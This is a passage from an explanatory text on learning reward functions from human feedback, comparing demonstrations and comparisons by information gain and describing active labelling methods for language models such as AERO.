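| Possible utilities | Reliability | Best comparison | Demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sets | β = 1 | 0.47 bits | 0.36 bits |
| Three sets | β = 1 | 0.26 bits | 0.38 bits |
| Three sets | Never wrong | 0.92 bits | 1.58 bits |

A comparison has only two possible responses, so it can provide at most 1 bit of information. A demonstration by someone who is never wrong identifies the right one of three sets, which provides log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. So it can be worth asking a person for a demonstration while many possibilities remain and for a comparison once only two are left, even if the person's reliability stays the same.

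Information gain also distinguishes the learner's uncertainty about the person's utilities from the person's own indecision. The learner in the first row can't predict whether the person will pick A or C, and the answer is informative. It also can't predict which of two paraphrases of B the person will pick, but that answer would be uninformative because the odds are even under both sets of utilities.

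However, the measure treats all uncertainty about the reward as equally important. Learning whether the utilities are 2, 1 and 0 or 2, 0 and 1 can provide up to one bit of information, even though A is the best answer either way.

### Demonstrations first, comparisons later

Jeon and colleagues tested the choice between demonstrations and comparisons on eight gridworlds in which the reward depended on the colours of the squares. The learner made ten queries in four of the gridworlds, and the researchers measured its regret in the other four, averaged over 50 true rewards. Demonstrations narrowed down the reward quickly and then stopped helping. Comparisons were slower but eventually narrowed it down further. A learner that could ask for either chose demonstrations early and comparisons later. It ended with lower regret than a learner using only demonstrations, and needed fewer queries to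 get there than one using only comparisons.

The experiment used a simpler selection rule. The simulated person never made mistakes, so each response ruled out some candidate rewards, and the learner chose the query that would leave the fewest candidates. The learner judged a comparison by its worst possible response but a demonstration by its average one, which favours demonstrations somewhat.

Earlier methods fixed this order in advance. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, 2019) uses demonstrations as a rough prior over rewards and then asks for comparisons. The prior shrinks the set of rewards that the comparisons have to distinguish, and in simulations the method needed far fewer comparisons than it did without demonstrations. Because it also uses comparisons, the method doesn't depend entirely on the demonstrations, which can be poor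 when a robot is hard to control. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) uses the same order but also considers how well the person can answer each question, so it asks for comparisons that people find easier.

Starting with demonstrations isn't right for everyone. Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons are more informative than demonstrations when people make many mistakes. With such people, a learner that starts with demonstrations would waste its first queries or, worse, end up with a misleading prior.

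Queries also differ in how much time and effort they take, and the learner can subtract a penalty for this from the expected gain. In the example with three sets of utilities and a person who is never wrong, comparisons can also identify the right set. Comparing A with B identifies it a third of the time, and otherwise one more comparison is enough, so the average is 1.67 comparisons. The demonstration is therefore better only if it takes less than 1.67 times as long as a comparison. Writing a good answer usually takes much longer than that, although reading two long answers can also be slow.

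### What the choice of type reveals

Often the person chooses what kind of feedback to give, and that choice is evidence of what they want. In the earlier example of the robot about to cross a rug, pressing the off switch didn't show whether the person minded the rug or no longer wanted the robot at the door. But if the person could also have steered the robot around the rug, someone who minded only the rug would probably have done that.

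Suppose stopping is worth 0 in either case. If the person cares about the rug, going around it is worth 2 and carrying on is worth −2. If the person doesn't want the robot at the door, both are worth −2. With β = 1 and even prior odds, pressing the switch raises the probability that the person doesn't want the robot at the door from 50% to 87%. If the person had no way to steer the robot, pressing the switch would leave that probability at 50%.

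This is also a case where simply multiplying likelihoods goes wrong, because the options that were available affect what each response means. Jeon and colleagues model the decision in two stages. The person first chooses a type of feedback:

P(type | r) ∝ exp(β₀ × average reward of the behaviour that type would lead to)

After choosing a type of feedback, people choose a particular response within that type, following the usual choice rule. The coefficient β₀ describes how well people choose between types, which can differ from how well they use each one.

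In a gridworld with lava and a goal, a simulated person could either correct the robot's path or switch it off. When every available correction led through lava, switching off was the better choice, and a learner that took this into account became more certain that lava was bad. When a correction was the better choice, the person's decision not to switch the robot off showed that they cared about reaching the goal. In both cases, this learner had lower regret than one that ignored the choice of feedback type, and the advantage grew with β₀.

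If people choose between feedback types at random, a learner that assumes otherwise does much worse. In the rug example, subtracting 2 for the effort of steering the robot lowers the probability after a press of the switch from 87% to 65%. If someone doesn't know they can steer the robot, the fact that they don't steer it isn't evidence about the reward. The model also applies only to deliberate feedback, since people don't choose the state of their room as a way to communicate.

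### When to ask about a language model's answers

Recent work on language models mostly uses comparisons and studies how to choose which ones to label. The method by Asghari and colleagues samples 16 answers to each prompt. An ensemble of 100 small networks, all attached to the same language model, predicts the oracle's choice for every pair, and the algorithm requests a label for the pair on which the predictions vary most. If half of the networks give the first answer a 90% chance of being chosen and the other half give it 10%, a label provides on average about 0.53 bits of information about which half is right, but it provides none if all the networks give 50%.

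In one example, the model must classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The pair of responses with the least variation is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the most is "positive" and "Neutral." A person's choice between the first pair would teach the model almost nothing about the task.

Choosing better pairs explains only part of the method's tenfold reduction in labels. A version that updated the policy just as often but used random pairs also did much better than standard RLHF. Both versions needed a small constant added to each training signal to keep performance from eventually collapsing.

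Every prompt still uses up a label in that method. Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, also decide which prompts to ask about. Their algorithm samples 20 answers to each prompt, and each reward model in an ensemble votes for the answer it scores highest. The disagreement is the entropy of the votes:

vote entropy = −Σ (share of votes) × log(share of votes)

The algorithm scores each prompt by the entropy of the ensemble's votes, which is 0 if all the votes go to one answer and 0.69 if they split evenly between two. In each batch, it sets the threshold that best separates high scores from low ones. Prompts above the threshold go to the oracle. For the rest, the ensemble labels the pair it is most confident about. These synthetic labels train the policy but never the reward models, which would otherwise be trained on their own predictions. The algorithm also drops pairs for which the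 reward models' average prediction shows no clear preference.

Singhal and colleagues compared this with DPO on fresh answers and with SEA, an earlier method that also looks for informative pairs. The table shows final length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, which uses an automatic judge, with the number of oracle labels in brackets.

| Model | Online DPO | SEA | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 12.9% (64,000) | 14.2% (45,300) | 15.3% (31,500) |
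| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 8.8% (64,000) | 11.5% (45,300) | 11.7% (27,300) |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 40.5% (38,400) | 44.4% (27,300) | 44.4% (18,300) |

AERO used 30–40% fewer labels than SEA and did at least as well, though only the result for Qwen shows a clear improvement in quality. Part of the saving came from how AERO chose which prompts to send to the oracle. Choosing the same share of prompts at random gave the policy a lower average win rate at every number of labels that could be compared.

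The oracle was a reward model that always gave the same answer to the same question, so the saving could be smaller with human labels, as with the method by Asghari and colleagues. The method also can't detect errors that all its reward models share. If the early labels trained them all to reward C's confident tone, they would all vote for C, the vote entropy would be 0, and the policy would train on a synthetic label preferring C. Having people label a small random sample of the undisputed prompts would catch some of these errors, but it would use up some of the labels saved.
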